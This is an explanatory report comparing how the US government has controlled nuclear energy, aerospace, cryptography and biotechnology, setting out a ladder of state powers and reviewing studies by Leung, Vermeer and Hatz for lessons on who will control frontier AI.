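# State and firm control of strategic technologies: what nuclear energy, aerospace, cryptography and biotechnology suggest about AI

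## What does it mean for a state to take control of a technology?

Nuclear energy, aerospace, cryptography and biotechnology each became important to US national security during the twentieth century. In each field, companies and researchers wanted to build, sell or publish things that federal officials preferred to keep to themselves, and the resulting settlements differed widely between fields. People who study AI governance have examined these histories because AI raises the same question of who ends up deciding how to use a technology that a private developer holds and a government regards as vital to security. The fullest comparison is Leung's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019).

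In this report, state control means any power a government has to decide who may develop, use, sell or publish a technology. Control comes in degrees, and the strongest is outright ownership.

### Strategic, general purpose and dual-use technologies

A strategic technology is one that a government thinks is important to both national security and the economy. Jet engines are an example. Airlines and air forces both depend on them, and a country that cannot make them has to buy them from one that can.

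A general purpose technology, such as electricity, is used across many sectors and keeps prompting new inventions in them. Leung credits the term to the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who described such technologies in 1992 as possible engines of growth.

"Dual use" has two meanings. In the narrower sense, a dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Satellite navigation, for example, guides both delivery vans and missiles. In the wider sense, a dual-use technology can do good or harm depending on who has it. Ammonium nitrate, for example, is both a fertiliser and an ingredient of bombs. Governments mostly want to have satellite navigation themselves, whereas with ammonium nitrate they mostly want to know who else has it.

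Leung says the state has three goals: economic growth, military strength and protection from the technology's dangers. With many technologies these goals conflict, which is one reason governments so often settle for partial control. Exports, for example, enrich domestic firms but may also arm a rival state.

Her thesis deals with technologies that are both strategic and general purpose, and whose developers can capture the economic value directly. If nobody can make money from a technology, the state has to pay for it anyway and has no private owner to negotiate with.

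### The control ladder

The control ladder in the table below arranges US government powers roughly by how much a firm can still decide for itself once the government has used them. The ladder is this reference's own and doesn't appear in any statute, and the researchers cited here sort the same powers in other ways.

| Rung | What the government can order | What the firm keeps | US legal power |
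|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | What the contract specifies | The right to refuse the sale, and all its other customers | Procurement |
| Funding | Conditions on the work it pays for | The choice to decline the money, and all other work | Research grants and contracts; Title III of the Defense Production Act |
| Export and secrecy rules | No transfer abroad without permission; no disclosure of certain inventions | Development and most sales at home | Export law; Invention Secrecy Act |
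| Licensing | No activity at all without permission | Ownership, management and profit, within the licence | A licensing statute for the technology |
| Compelled production | Acceptance of government orders, ahead of other customers | Ownership, payment and spare capacity | Title I of the Defense Production Act |
| Part-ownership | What its shares and the purchase agreement allow | The other shares and, usually, daily management | Equity purchase |
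| Full ownership or monopoly | Everything | At most a contractor's role | A nationalisation law or a statutory monopoly |

A government that only buys a technology has the power of a customer. That power can be considerable if the government is the largest customer or wants a version built to its own design, but the firm can still refuse terms it dislikes. Anthropic did so in early 2026, in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its AI model.

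**Funding.** The influence a government gains by funding research depends on the type of funding. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a review of the US government's existing powers over AI, found that a National Science Foundation grant gives the government little access or influence, while a classified project run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, gives it a great deal. The government can also require review before publication as a condition of funding.

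The government can provide larger sums through the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 as the US mobilised for the Cold War. Title III lets the president support firms whose output national defence requires, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. The government has used it well outside the arms industry. *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, describes a decision that authorised the Secretary of War to make purchases and provide financial support for new oil production and refining capacity.

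**Export and secrecy rules** let the government constrain a firm that has taken no public money and signed no contract. An export control requires government permission to send goods, software or knowledge abroad. It can also apply inside the country. If an engineer in California shares controlled knowledge with a foreign colleague there, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's country. Export rules can therefore change whom a company hires and which students a university admits to a project. Governments also limit foreign investment, because a foreign shareholder may gain access to the technology without anything crossing a border.

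The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is much narrower. It lets the patent office keep an invention in a patent application secret when disclosing it would harm national security. The Act doesn't cover inventions for which no one has applied for a patent, and Fischer and colleagues doubted that it could do much to control AI, where researchers publish new results online almost immediately.

Export controls are also quick to impose. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that the executive can change them, or invoke emergency economic powers against a foreign threat, without the approval of Congress. The executive would need that approval to expropriate a company.

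**Licensing.** Export rules let a firm do anything at home that they don't specifically prohibit. Under a licensing statute, a firm needs a regulator's approval before it can act, and the regulator can attach conditions or withdraw permission later. Civilian nuclear reactors in the US are licensed this way, but AI models are not. According to *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay in The Cairo Review, the June 2026 executive order on advanced models rejected licensing and offered developers a voluntary way to give the government early access.

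A state can compel a company to produce for it without taking ownership. Title I of the US Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept a federal contract and fill it before its other orders. The company is paid, but it can no longer choose which orders to fill first. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that, to use this power, the president must find that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

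The Act's original Title II also let the president requisition property, but that title lapsed on June 30, 1953 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The remaining provisions let the government have its orders filled first, but not take over a factory. It is also unclear how Title I would apply to an AI company. In 2021 Fischer and colleagues found it hard to imagine how the government would apply the Act to AI, and suggested specialised chips as a plausible target. In 2023 the Biden administration instead used the Act to require developers of powerful models to report safety-test results and large computing clusters.

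Most of these powers also expire unless Congress renews them. In December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending law of September 2026, which funds the government until December 11 at the latest, included a further extension for defence production, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026 would extend the Act to 2031. It would also limit the Title I power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, which could narrow the legal basis for this rung.

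**Part-ownership.** A government can buy shares in a company, as the Trump administration did with the chipmaker Intel. This may give it very little power to direct the company, depending on how many votes the shares carry and the terms of the purchase agreement. The House bill would limit equity investments under the Defense Production Act, which suggests that some members of Congress think the current rules are too loose.

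A state can take control of a technology through nationalisation, which transfers a private firm or its assets to government ownership. It can also create a statutory monopoly, which reserves an activity for the state by law, so that private firms can enter only on the state's terms. The main US example of such a monopoly is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act included an unusual secrecy rule, often called "born secret", under which information relevant to making nuclear weapons is classified from the moment somebody thinks of it, whoever that person works for. Fischer and colleagues thought a similar rule for AI very unlikely without a large rise in security fears, and reported that many legal experts would consider it unconstitutional. The Cairo Review lists further obstacles to seizing an AI company, including compensation, liability and intellectual property.

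The ladder is a simplification in at least two ways. The same statute can appear on several rungs, as the Defense Production Act does. The order of the rungs is also only approximate. A company could lose most of its market to an export ban and might lose nothing when the government holds shares without votes. Part-ownership still ranks higher because shares can give the government a say over everything the company does.

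The general order has some outside support. Fischer and colleagues ranked their ten powers by a different test, how likely the government was to use them on AI for security reasons. Research funding, foreign investment limits and export controls came first, the Defense Production Act came eighth and "born secret" came last. Their list covers only direct powers under existing law and does not include licensing, share purchases or monopoly.

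### Why "did the state take over?" is a poor question

Ownership is a bad guide to whether a state controls a technology, although most people would judge by it. An engine maker with no government shareholder might sell mainly to the air force, need permission for each foreign sale, and have to keep foreign engineers away from its best designs. The state would then decide most of what matters at the company. A government could also own a fifth of a carmaker but never vote its shares, leaving the managers to do as they please.

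Governments have long understood the difference between owning a company and controlling it. Leung cites the economist Raymond Vernon, who observed that governments wanting influence over multinational companies were often reluctant to nationalise them outright and preferred indirect arrangements. Under some of these, the company went on managing properties it no longer formally owned. The Cairo Review argues that China, by contrast, has little need to own its AI companies because it can steer them through registration rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power.

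Writers on AI call growing government control over firms that stay in private hands "soft nationalisation". *Soft Nationalization* is an essay on how the US government might gain power over AI companies. In the discussion below it, one of its writers remarked that owning frontier AI differs from controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. It is therefore more useful to ask about each decision separately, such as who can stop a release, who can demand a copy and who chooses the customers.

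Treating control as a matter of degree can make forecasts too vague to test, however. If every export rule and every grant counts as some control, a forecast that "the state will exert more control" is almost impossible to get wrong, because governments nearly always do something about a technology they consider strategic. A forecast worth testing has to specify the degree of control, the decision it applies to and the date by which the change should have happened.

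### Why the answer matters for AI

A handful of private laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models, and plans for making those models safe depend on who will control them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a company policy that requires stronger safeguards for models with dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and AI self-improvement. It works as long as OpenAI decides what to release. If a military customer could override the company, the same safeguards would need a basis in law or in the military's own rules, and anyone seeking them would have to persuade officials and legislators. A plan that relies on the government to halt a dangerous project requires the government to have the legal power to do so, which it does not gain by buying or funding AI. In mid-2026 the US had not settled who would control these models. When the government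 restricted access to one of Anthropic's models that June, The Cairo Review found that officials, laboratories and cloud providers appeared to have improvised the decision between them.

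## Who made the comparisons, and how did they choose their cases?

At least three studies have compared several earlier technologies to learn about AI, and dozens more have drawn lessons from nuclear technology. Of the three, only Leung's was meant to predict how the government, companies and researchers would behave towards each other. The other two are about what policy the US should adopt, or which existing arrangement AI governance could borrow. This difference in purpose explains much of the disagreement over which technologies to compare with AI.

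### Leung's life-cycle model

Leung wrote her thesis in international relations. Thoughts in Between's *Jade Leung* (2021), a podcast interview about the thesis, introduces her as the first Head of Research and Partnerships at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Her central claim is that strategic, general purpose technologies go through a similar pattern of politics as they mature. If so, a model of the older cases can help forecast what will happen with AI.

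The model has three actors. The state is the national government, and firms are the companies that develop and sell the technology. Leung defines researchers as people who work on it at universities and non-profit institutions. That definition fits AI rather badly, because leading research laboratories increasingly belong to companies, as Leung says, and her forecast about researchers' influence refers to protests by employees of AI firms.

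Each actor's goals stay the same throughout. The state wants growth, strength and safety, firms want profit, and researchers want to do research, for some mixture of prestige, money and curiosity. The actors' means of pursuing these goals change, and Leung sorts them into four kinds: research funding, innovation capacity, the legislative environment and public concern. A resource for one actor can be a constraint on another.

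Researchers need funding, which governments and companies usually provide with conditions. The state funds research first because it can tolerate work that may never lead to a product, and private investors take over once the commercial value is clearer. Innovation capacity, the ability to push the technology forward, also shifts toward firms. Universities and government laboratories have much of it at the start, but firms are better at turning discoveries into products and build up the infrastructure to do so.

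The state gains influence through the law, which only it can change. This power becomes more useful once there are specific products and companies for laws to target. Public concern also grows. It constrains firms, whose customers and staff are members of the public, and governments, which people expect to respond. Researchers can use it to their advantage. So as a technology matures, the government becomes less able to build it but better able to regulate the companies that can.

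Leung divides the life cycle into three phases. In "emergence and promise", discoveries open a new field, and universities and government laboratories do most of the work, largely with public money. "Commercialisation and proliferation" begins when companies and private investors see that they can make money. Start-ups appear and the market becomes international. Armed forces take more interest, often after someone has used the technology successfully in combat, and other countries begin to catch up with the US. In "consolidation and contestation", a few large firms dominate and their conflicts with the state get worse. This phase typically starts with an accident or a well-publicised misuse, which frightens the public and gives legislators a reason to act.

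The phases vary a lot in length. In Leung's chronology, cryptography passes through two phases between 1970 and 1990, whereas aerospace, which she dates from the start of the space age in 1957, stays in emergence and promise until 1991. She dates AI's emergence from 1956 to 2012 and its commercialisation from 2013, so the phase with the most conflict was still to come when she wrote in 2019. These dates involve a good deal of judgement. Leung says the start of the life cycle is often hard to define and that consolidation need not begin with a sudden event. Someone who already knows a technology's history therefore has some freedom to place the phase boundaries where the model fits best.

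Leung looks for synergies and conflicts between each pair of actors. Two actors have a synergy when their goals align and their resources complement each other, and a conflict when their goals clash and at least one can obstruct the other. She describes seven of these relationships and predicts whether each will strengthen or weaken as the technology matures.

| Relationship | Type | Predicted change | Leung's reason |
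|---|---|---|---|
| The state depends on firms' commercial technology | Synergy | Stronger | Firms get better at innovation while government capacity falls behind |
| The state tries to stop firms from spreading the technology | Conflict | Stronger | Firms want foreign markets; the state fears adversaries and accidents |
| Firms face public backlash for selling to the state | Conflict | Stronger, where the public scrutinises firms | Military sales can damage a firm's other business |
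| The state supports early research | Synergy | Weaker | Private money replaces public money |
| The state restricts the spread of researchers' knowledge and talent | Conflict | Stronger | Researchers want to work freely; the state comes to see a security risk |
| Firms support research | Synergy | Stronger | Firms want discoveries to sell; researchers need funding |
| Researchers clash with firms over ethics and social effects | Conflict | Stronger | Firms can profit from things that researchers object to |

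Six of the seven relationships get stronger, including both cooperation and conflict between the state and firms. The model would therefore fit a period in which the government signed many more contracts with AI companies and blocked a few more of their exports, or one with a few more contracts and many more blocked exports. This makes it more useful for identifying what the actors will argue about than for predicting who will win. None of the seven relationships concerns ownership, and there is no rule for working out how far up the control ladder a government will go when it both needs a firm's products and fears their spread.

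Leung says she built the model from the existing literature and "general intuition", then refined it as she worked through the historical cases. A good fit with those cases is weaker evidence than a good fit with a case she had not yet studied, so the course of AI since 2019 is a more informative test.

### Why Leung left out nuclear technology

Leung required each case to be a strategic, general purpose technology that came from a leading technological power and was old enough to have gone through the whole life cycle. Leung considered seven candidates and rated each on three properties.

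| Technology | Generality | Security relevance | Economic value | Chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | High | High | High | Yes |
| Biotechnology | High | High | High | Yes |
| Aerospace | Moderate | High | High | Yes |
| Nuclear technology | Low | High | High | No |
| Microprocessors | High | Low | High | No |
| Lasers | Moderate | Low | Moderate | No |
| Nanotechnology | High | Unclear | Unclear | No |

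She chose the three that ranked highest overall: aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. Nuclear technology fell short only on generality. If low counts as one point, moderate as two and high as three, biotechnology and cryptography score nine, aerospace scores eight, and nuclear technology and microprocessors score seven. A "moderate" rather than a "low" for generality would have put nuclear technology level with aerospace.

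Leung has a decent reason to care about generality. She expects firms to pursue a technology with many uses because it offers many ways to make money, and researchers to stay involved because new uses keep appearing. A technology used mainly for bombs and power stations might well have different politics. Still, leaving out nuclear technology removed the main American example of a state monopoly from a study meant to predict how states behave.

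For each case she kept, Leung asked what each actor wanted, what helped or constrained it, and how outside events, such as accidents or shifts in international security, changed its relations with the other actors. Her evidence includes laws, presidential directives, speeches, company reports and other scholars' work, and her assessment is qualitative throughout.

Leung's three cases are all American, and her account of AI is also about the US. She chose the US because it led in a range of critical technologies for much of the twentieth century, and most of those industries have had time to mature. Staying in one country also let her examine particular agencies and laws closely. But three American cases cannot show whether the pattern depends on American institutions, and they offer no direct evidence on how China will treat its AI companies.

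### Comparisons that kept nuclear technology in

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan had a more practical purpose, which was to recommend a national security policy for AI. Their *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, published by the Belfer Center in 2017, drew lessons from four earlier transformative military technologies: nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology. Nuclear technology is an obvious choice if the test is military importance, even though it has few uses.

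Allen and Chan proposed that policy should preserve US technological leadership, support peaceful and commercial use, and reduce the risk of catastrophe. Leung later attributed three similar goals to the state, but she was explaining what governments do, whereas Allen and Chan were advising a government on what it should do. Unlike a forecast, advice can rarely be shown to be wrong by events, particularly if nobody follows it.

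*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Allen and Chan's view that technologies of this kind can force governments to rethink their strategy, as nuclear weapons did, and can briefly make proposals viable that would normally look extreme. During such a period, a government that usually relies on contracts and export rules might move up several levels of control at once, which a model of gradual change would not predict.

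Vermeer (2024), a scientist at the research organisation RAND, started *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* from proposals that others had already made. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects the peaceful use of nuclear technology. Others had called for the kind of openness that shaped the early internet, or for a moratorium like the one geneticists observed in the 1970s. Vermeer wanted to know how closely the older technologies resembled AI. He examined nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, partly because they differ so much from one another.

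For each technology, Vermeer gives a short history and lists its similarities to and differences from generative AI. He also records which of four characteristics it had: security or safety risks, dual use, high barriers to entry, and physical assets that someone could control. Nuclear technology had all four. Encryption products carried security risks and had military uses, but the barriers to entry were low and there was no physical material to control. The internet ran on hardware that governments could control, and it posed no obvious danger at first. Genetic engineering was risky and involved physical materials, but the barriers to entry were low.

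Vermeer's conclusions depend on how AI turns out. If it is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, an international system like the nuclear one may suit it. If the risks are minimal, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but easy to develop, he leans towards the approach used for genetic engineering, where trusted scientific bodies helped researchers agree on rules. He warns against repeating the government's attempt to restrict encryption. Because he doesn't predict which situation will arise, later events cannot easily prove him right or wrong.

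Vermeer also draws lessons from the cases as a group. Rules work better when the people they affect agree on their purpose, and governments do better when they plan from the start to work with the private sector. Effective controls also tend to focus on physical things, since knowledge and software are much harder to contain.

The point about physical things is the most useful for thinking about state control of AI. A government can track shipments of specialised chips, but a trained model is a file that people can copy. Vermeer thinks controlling the hardware may not work if developers can eventually build dangerous models on general-purpose computers, and that aggressive attempts could bring national security into conflict with economic strength. He notes that the Commerce Department was already using export controls on AI hardware to protect the US lead, so Leung's "low" rating for the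 security relevance of microprocessors looks dated.

Vermeer's lesson from the nuclear monopoly is less convincing. Some US officials expected the country to remain the only nuclear power indefinitely, until the Soviet Union tested a weapon in 1949, and Vermeer suggests that a monopoly over frontier AI might prove just as unrealistic. But the Soviet test ended only America's monopoly among nations. American companies still needed their government's permission to work with nuclear materials, so a government can lose its lead over foreign rivals and still have full control of its own firms.

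Vermeer and Leung also describe biotechnology differently. Leung rates its security relevance as high, while Vermeer records genetic engineering as not dual use. The main reason is that Leung considers biotechnology as a whole, whereas Vermeer deliberately excludes biological weapons and looks at genetic research as it stood in the 1970s and at the later editing of human embryos. Neither choice is a mistake, but a finding about "biotechnology" in one study may not apply to the other. The same problem arises with the term "AI", which covers both chatbots and targeting systems.

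### What AI researchers have taken from the nuclear case

Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. She searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language works and left out any that mentioned the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory.

Several of these works are about secrecy. Katja Grace studied the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempt to keep research on nuclear fission secret before the atomic bomb existed, and found that it had limited or ambiguous success at best. Toby Ord looked at the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, and found that Soviet spies had got past its security. He concluded that an AI project could not rely on secrecy to keep its rivals far behind, and so should not put off safety work until the last moment.

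Others study attempts at international control. The Baruch Plan, which the US presented to the United Nations after the Second World War, would have given an international organisation a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and they expect rivals to refuse any AI agreement that does the same. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came later, once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

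Many writers have proposed an IAEA for AI, though Hatz finds that most analyses also stress the IAEA model's limits. Inspectors can count and weigh uranium, but software is harder to monitor, and private companies develop most of it. Some researchers would therefore regulate advanced chips roughly as governments regulate nuclear material. Sastry and colleagues, who develop this idea, concede that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that releasing a trained model could undermine hardware controls.

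Some newer works look at nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Wasil and colleagues would require AI developers to show that certain risks stay below a set threshold, as nuclear safety regulation does. Trout examines nuclear liability law, which often holds a plant's operator responsible for accidents, caps its liability, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. These proposals come closest to the licensing rung of the ladder and assume that private firms will keep developing AI.

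Most of the rest concerns relations between countries, so it is less useful for understanding how a government treats its own firms. Hatz herself lists early state control of nuclear technology as one of the ways it differs from AI, where private companies lead.

Hatz argues that the analogy can be valuable even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps people spot approaches that are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. This is a fair defence of reading nuclear history, but it doesn't help with forecasting. If the differences are as instructive as the similarities, no evidence could count against the analogy. She also repeats warnings from the works she reviewed that nuclear technology is a single case and that nobody can rerun history to see what would have happened under another policy.

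### How the studies compare

Agreement between these studies is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the people who write them often know each other. For example, Allan Dafoe helped Leung refine the idea of a strategic general purpose technology and later examined her thesis. He also co-wrote a study of the Baruch Plan that Hatz relies on heavily.

Leung is the only one of them who made forecasts about AI that later events can test. Her abstract gives directions of change without dates or amounts, so anyone checking the forecasts has to decide how much change would count as confirming them.

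| Study | Cases | Method | Testable forecasts about AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfer Center (Allen and Chan) | Nuclear, aerospace, cyber, biotechnology | Lessons from past US policy, with three goals for future policy | No; recommendations |
| Leung | Aerospace, biotechnology, cryptography | A model of three actors over three phases, refined against US case studies and then applied to AI | Yes; more state control, a split among firms over military work, less influence for researchers |
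| Vermeer | Nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products, genetic engineering | Short histories, compared with generative AI on shared characteristics | No; three conditional scenarios |
| Hatz | Nuclear technology | Systematic review of 43 works | No; a survey of other researchers' lessons |

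## How did the US government come to own nuclear technology, and why did it let firms in?

The US government began at the top of the control ladder with nuclear technology, the case that Leung left out. It had paid for almost everything. Over the next fifty years or so, it passed parts of the industry to private firms, but it kept the power to declare a private inventor's work secret.

### The wartime project and the 1946 monopoly

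The Manhattan Project, which some people now want to copy for AI, depended on private companies. The Army directed it and the government owned the plants, but firms built and ran most of them under contract. DuPont built and ran the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. Union Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium.

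Enrichment is the step that worried officials most in later decades. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily. Raising that share to 2–4% makes fuel for a typical power reactor, and raising it much further makes material for a bomb. A country that can enrich uranium for reactors can usually learn to enrich it for bombs.

Companies also worked on the gas centrifuge, an enrichment method that the project abandoned. It spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope collects near the wall. According to *The American Gas Centrifuge* (Waters, 2003), in 1940 the government's Uranium Committee assigned the machines for a pilot plant to Westinghouse and the plant itself to Standard Oil. One machine ran for 93 days, but a longer machine failed in tests. As the customer, the government could end the work by stopping payment, and it ended the work in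 January 1944.

In 1945 the US had very little private nuclear industry to nationalise. Congress had to decide whether to let one start, and in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 it chose not to for the time being. The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to own fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could produce it. Companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to transfer the ore. In Public Law 235 (1951), Congress restated the central ban on possessing or transferring fissionable material without the Commission's authority.

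The patent section of the 1946 Act, Public Law No. 585, came closest to expropriation. It barred new patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and it revoked existing ones in return for "just compensation". Some critics called the patent rules "socialistic", according to *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. Senator Eugene Millikin defended them, arguing that private industry should not profit from technology that taxpayers had funded.

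The Act's secrecy rule, nicknamed "born secret", created a category called Restricted Data, which covered the use of fissionable material to generate power as well as the making of weapons. Even a better design for a power reactor could therefore be a state secret, unless the Commission judged it safe to publish.

Congress did not intend all of this to be permanent. The Act's stated purposes included assisting private research and, once enforceable safeguards against destructive use had been devised, sharing information about industrial applications.

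### Letting firms in

By 1954 the case for a complete monopoly had weakened. The Soviet Union had its own bomb, Britain was building a reactor to generate electricity, and President Eisenhower had offered at the United Nations to share peaceful nuclear technology. He wanted that effort to include American reactors and preferred that taxpayers not fund them all. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 began the partial return to private ownership, and three later changes extended it.

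| Change | What the government wanted | What firms gained | What the government kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 1954 | Private money for power reactors, and a peaceful use of the atom to show other countries | Licensed ownership of reactors; patents on civilian inventions | Ownership of the fuel, enrichment, licensing and secrecy |
| Price-Anderson Act, 1957 | Companies willing to build the reactors | A cap on liability for accidents, with public money behind it | All its powers under the 1954 Act |
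| Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act, 1964 | An end to its role as owner of a commercial industry's fuel | Ownership of fuel, under licence | Enrichment, licensing and secrecy |
| Access to enrichment technology, 1971 | Private money for new enrichment plants | Secret data, and permission to do research with it | Its three existing plants, licensing and secrecy |

The 1954 Act ended the government's monopoly on reactors and let companies own them under licence. Companies soon showed interest. In the mid-1950s the Atomic Energy Commission reported that it had issued three construction permits for power reactors and signed the first contract in a programme for government and industry to develop reactors together. But a company that owned a reactor still had to lease its fuel from the Commission, so the government was both its regulator and its only fuel supplier.

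Firms needed more than permission to own reactors, because a serious accident could have bankrupted them. A 1957 study for the Commission estimated that the worst accident could cause about $7 billion in property damage, but private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. Reactor manufacturers told Congress that they could not risk their companies on the difference. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners bought the private insurance, the government promised up to $500 million more, and the law capped total liability at the sum of the two. The public thus took on part of the risk without getting any ownership in return. Victims of a very large accident also bore some of the risk, since their losses above the cap would have gone uncompensated unless Congress chose to pay.

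By 1964 it seemed odd for the government to lease fuel to an industry that was supposed to become commercial. A law passed that year let companies own their nuclear fuel. After a set date in 1973, power companies could no longer lease it and had to own it.

Enrichment took much longer to open to private firms. Abajian and Fishman, the chairman of Electro-Nucleonics and his assistant, wrote in *Supplying enriched uranium* (1973) that it was the only part of the fuel cycle still entirely in government hands. Their company hoped to enter the business. Two years earlier the Commission had dropped its policy of keeping private industry out. It had since given seven companies, including Exxon Nuclear, General Electric and Westinghouse, access to its secret enrichment data, but none had volunteered to build a plant. The government began one itself at Piketon, Ohio, in the late 1970s and abandoned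 it in 1985. It sold its enrichment business in 1998 by privatising the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC).

The US government opened nuclear activities to private firms roughly in order of how far each was from making a bomb. Firms could own reactors from 1954 and fuel from 1964, but the government ran the enrichment plants until the 1990s and still owns the weapons plants.

### When the government classified private work

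The secrecy rule mattered more once private companies were doing their own research. Ordinary classification under an executive order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act has no such limit, as Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) explains. The government used or threatened to use the power to classify private information in at least three episodes involving commercial developers.

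The gas centrifuge came back to the US through Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist who had helped to develop a small, reliable version while a prisoner in the Soviet Union. At the US government's request, he reproduced it in an unclassified project at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960. Officials were alarmed at how easily a country might hide a centrifuge plant. A Union Carbide study of February 1960, published in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), estimated that a small plant would need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or thousands for gaseous diffusion.

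American companies saw commercial potential in the gas centrifuge. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) reports that in 1960 John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the secretary of state that General Electric and Dow Chemical wanted to develop it without secrecy. The Commission instead classified new work as Restricted Data. Its guide covered improved machines, including those whose outer wall moved at 400 metres per second or more. Zippe had already published results at 350 metres per second, so the Commission left public work alone and tried to protect the next stage of development.

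The companies lost the chance to develop and sell centrifuges on their own terms. In 1965 the Commission went further and restricted private industry's access to its latest centrifuge data. Burr reports that by the end of 1966 the Commission had cleared no more than about 600 people for centrifuge secrets, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and roughly half a million for nuclear weapons. Firms were left with contract work. Union Carbide and the Garrett Corporation developed centrifuges for the government, and Electro-Nucleonics obtained the rights to a related machine that purified influenza vaccine.

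American firms had money and a commercial interest in centrifuges, but the best design had come from Soviet laboratories by way of a university project, so it would be a stretch to say that the firms had the technology first. The more advanced programmes outside the Soviet Union were in West Germany and the Netherlands, beyond the reach of US law, so the US government had to persuade those governments to classify the work too. They agreed informally in 1960 and 1961. The designs stayed secret until the mid-1970s, when the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole some from the Netherlands.

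**KMS Fusion.** Around 1968 the physicist Keith Brueckner, working on a small AEC contract, calculated that lasers might compress a pellet of hydrogen fuel until it fused. He was also a consultant to KMS Industries, a Michigan company whose head, Keeve Siegel, wanted to build a reactor based on the idea. Because hydrogen bombs also work by compressing their fuel, AEC security officials told Brueckner in 1969 that his work was classified and that he must stop, according to his account in *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008). He and Siegel appealed to the Commission, and its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, let them continue. Brueckner estimated the delay at a few months.

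KMS Fusion opened in 1971, with private money from Siegel and later Burmah Oil. It could not publish the details of its methods, and Wellerstein found signs in Brueckner's papers that every participant had to be a US citizen. The company kept its laboratory and the right to seek patents, although one patent that Brueckner applied for in 1970 was not granted until 1981. By 1976 it was working under government contracts, and *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (GAO, 1978), a report by Congress's auditors, found that it had fully met the contracts' terms. The report also credits KMS Fusion with producing the first neutrons from laser fusion in the US, in May 1974.

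Whether the idea was really private is disputed. Mehlhorn (2024) reports in *From KMS Fusion to HB11 Energy and Xcimer Energy* that Livermore, a government weapons laboratory, already had a secret laser-fusion programme by 1963. Brueckner said he had not known of it, but as a government consultant in 1953 he had learned how hydrogen bombs work, and public money funded his first calculations. His account also needs some caution because he remembered the Commission as strict but fair nearly forty years later, whereas Wellerstein noted that letters from the time give a less friendly picture.

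The government also became slightly less secretive. Brueckner's patent applications led it to declassify some of Livermore's early work in the 1970s, according to Inverse. A private competitor had made it harder for the weapons laboratories to keep quiet, partly because somebody else would have got the credit and the patents if they had.

The SILEX process is the clearest case of a private developer reaching a nuclear technology before the government. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had been working since 1992 on this way to enrich uranium with lasers, and in 1996 USEC, then still government-owned, bought the rights to evaluate and develop it. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) announced that the energy secretary had classified parts of the process in June 2001. Officials worried that a cheaper way to make reactor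 fuel might also be a cheaper way to make bomb material.

The department again relied on the Atomic Energy Act, but a 1998 regulation let only the secretary or deputy secretary classify privately generated information and required the department to give public notice when they did. The owners did not contest the decision. They had had time to prepare, since the US and Australia had signed a cooperation agreement in May 2000, and both governments classified the technology, according to the company's own account, *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*.

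Silex could no longer show its process to whomever it liked, which also narrowed its choice of partners, but it kept its commercial stake. Laser Focus World's *Laser Isotope Separation* reported that General Electric later agreed to pay Silex royalties of up to 12%. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the US nuclear regulator also licensed a General Electric-Hitachi plant that would use the process.

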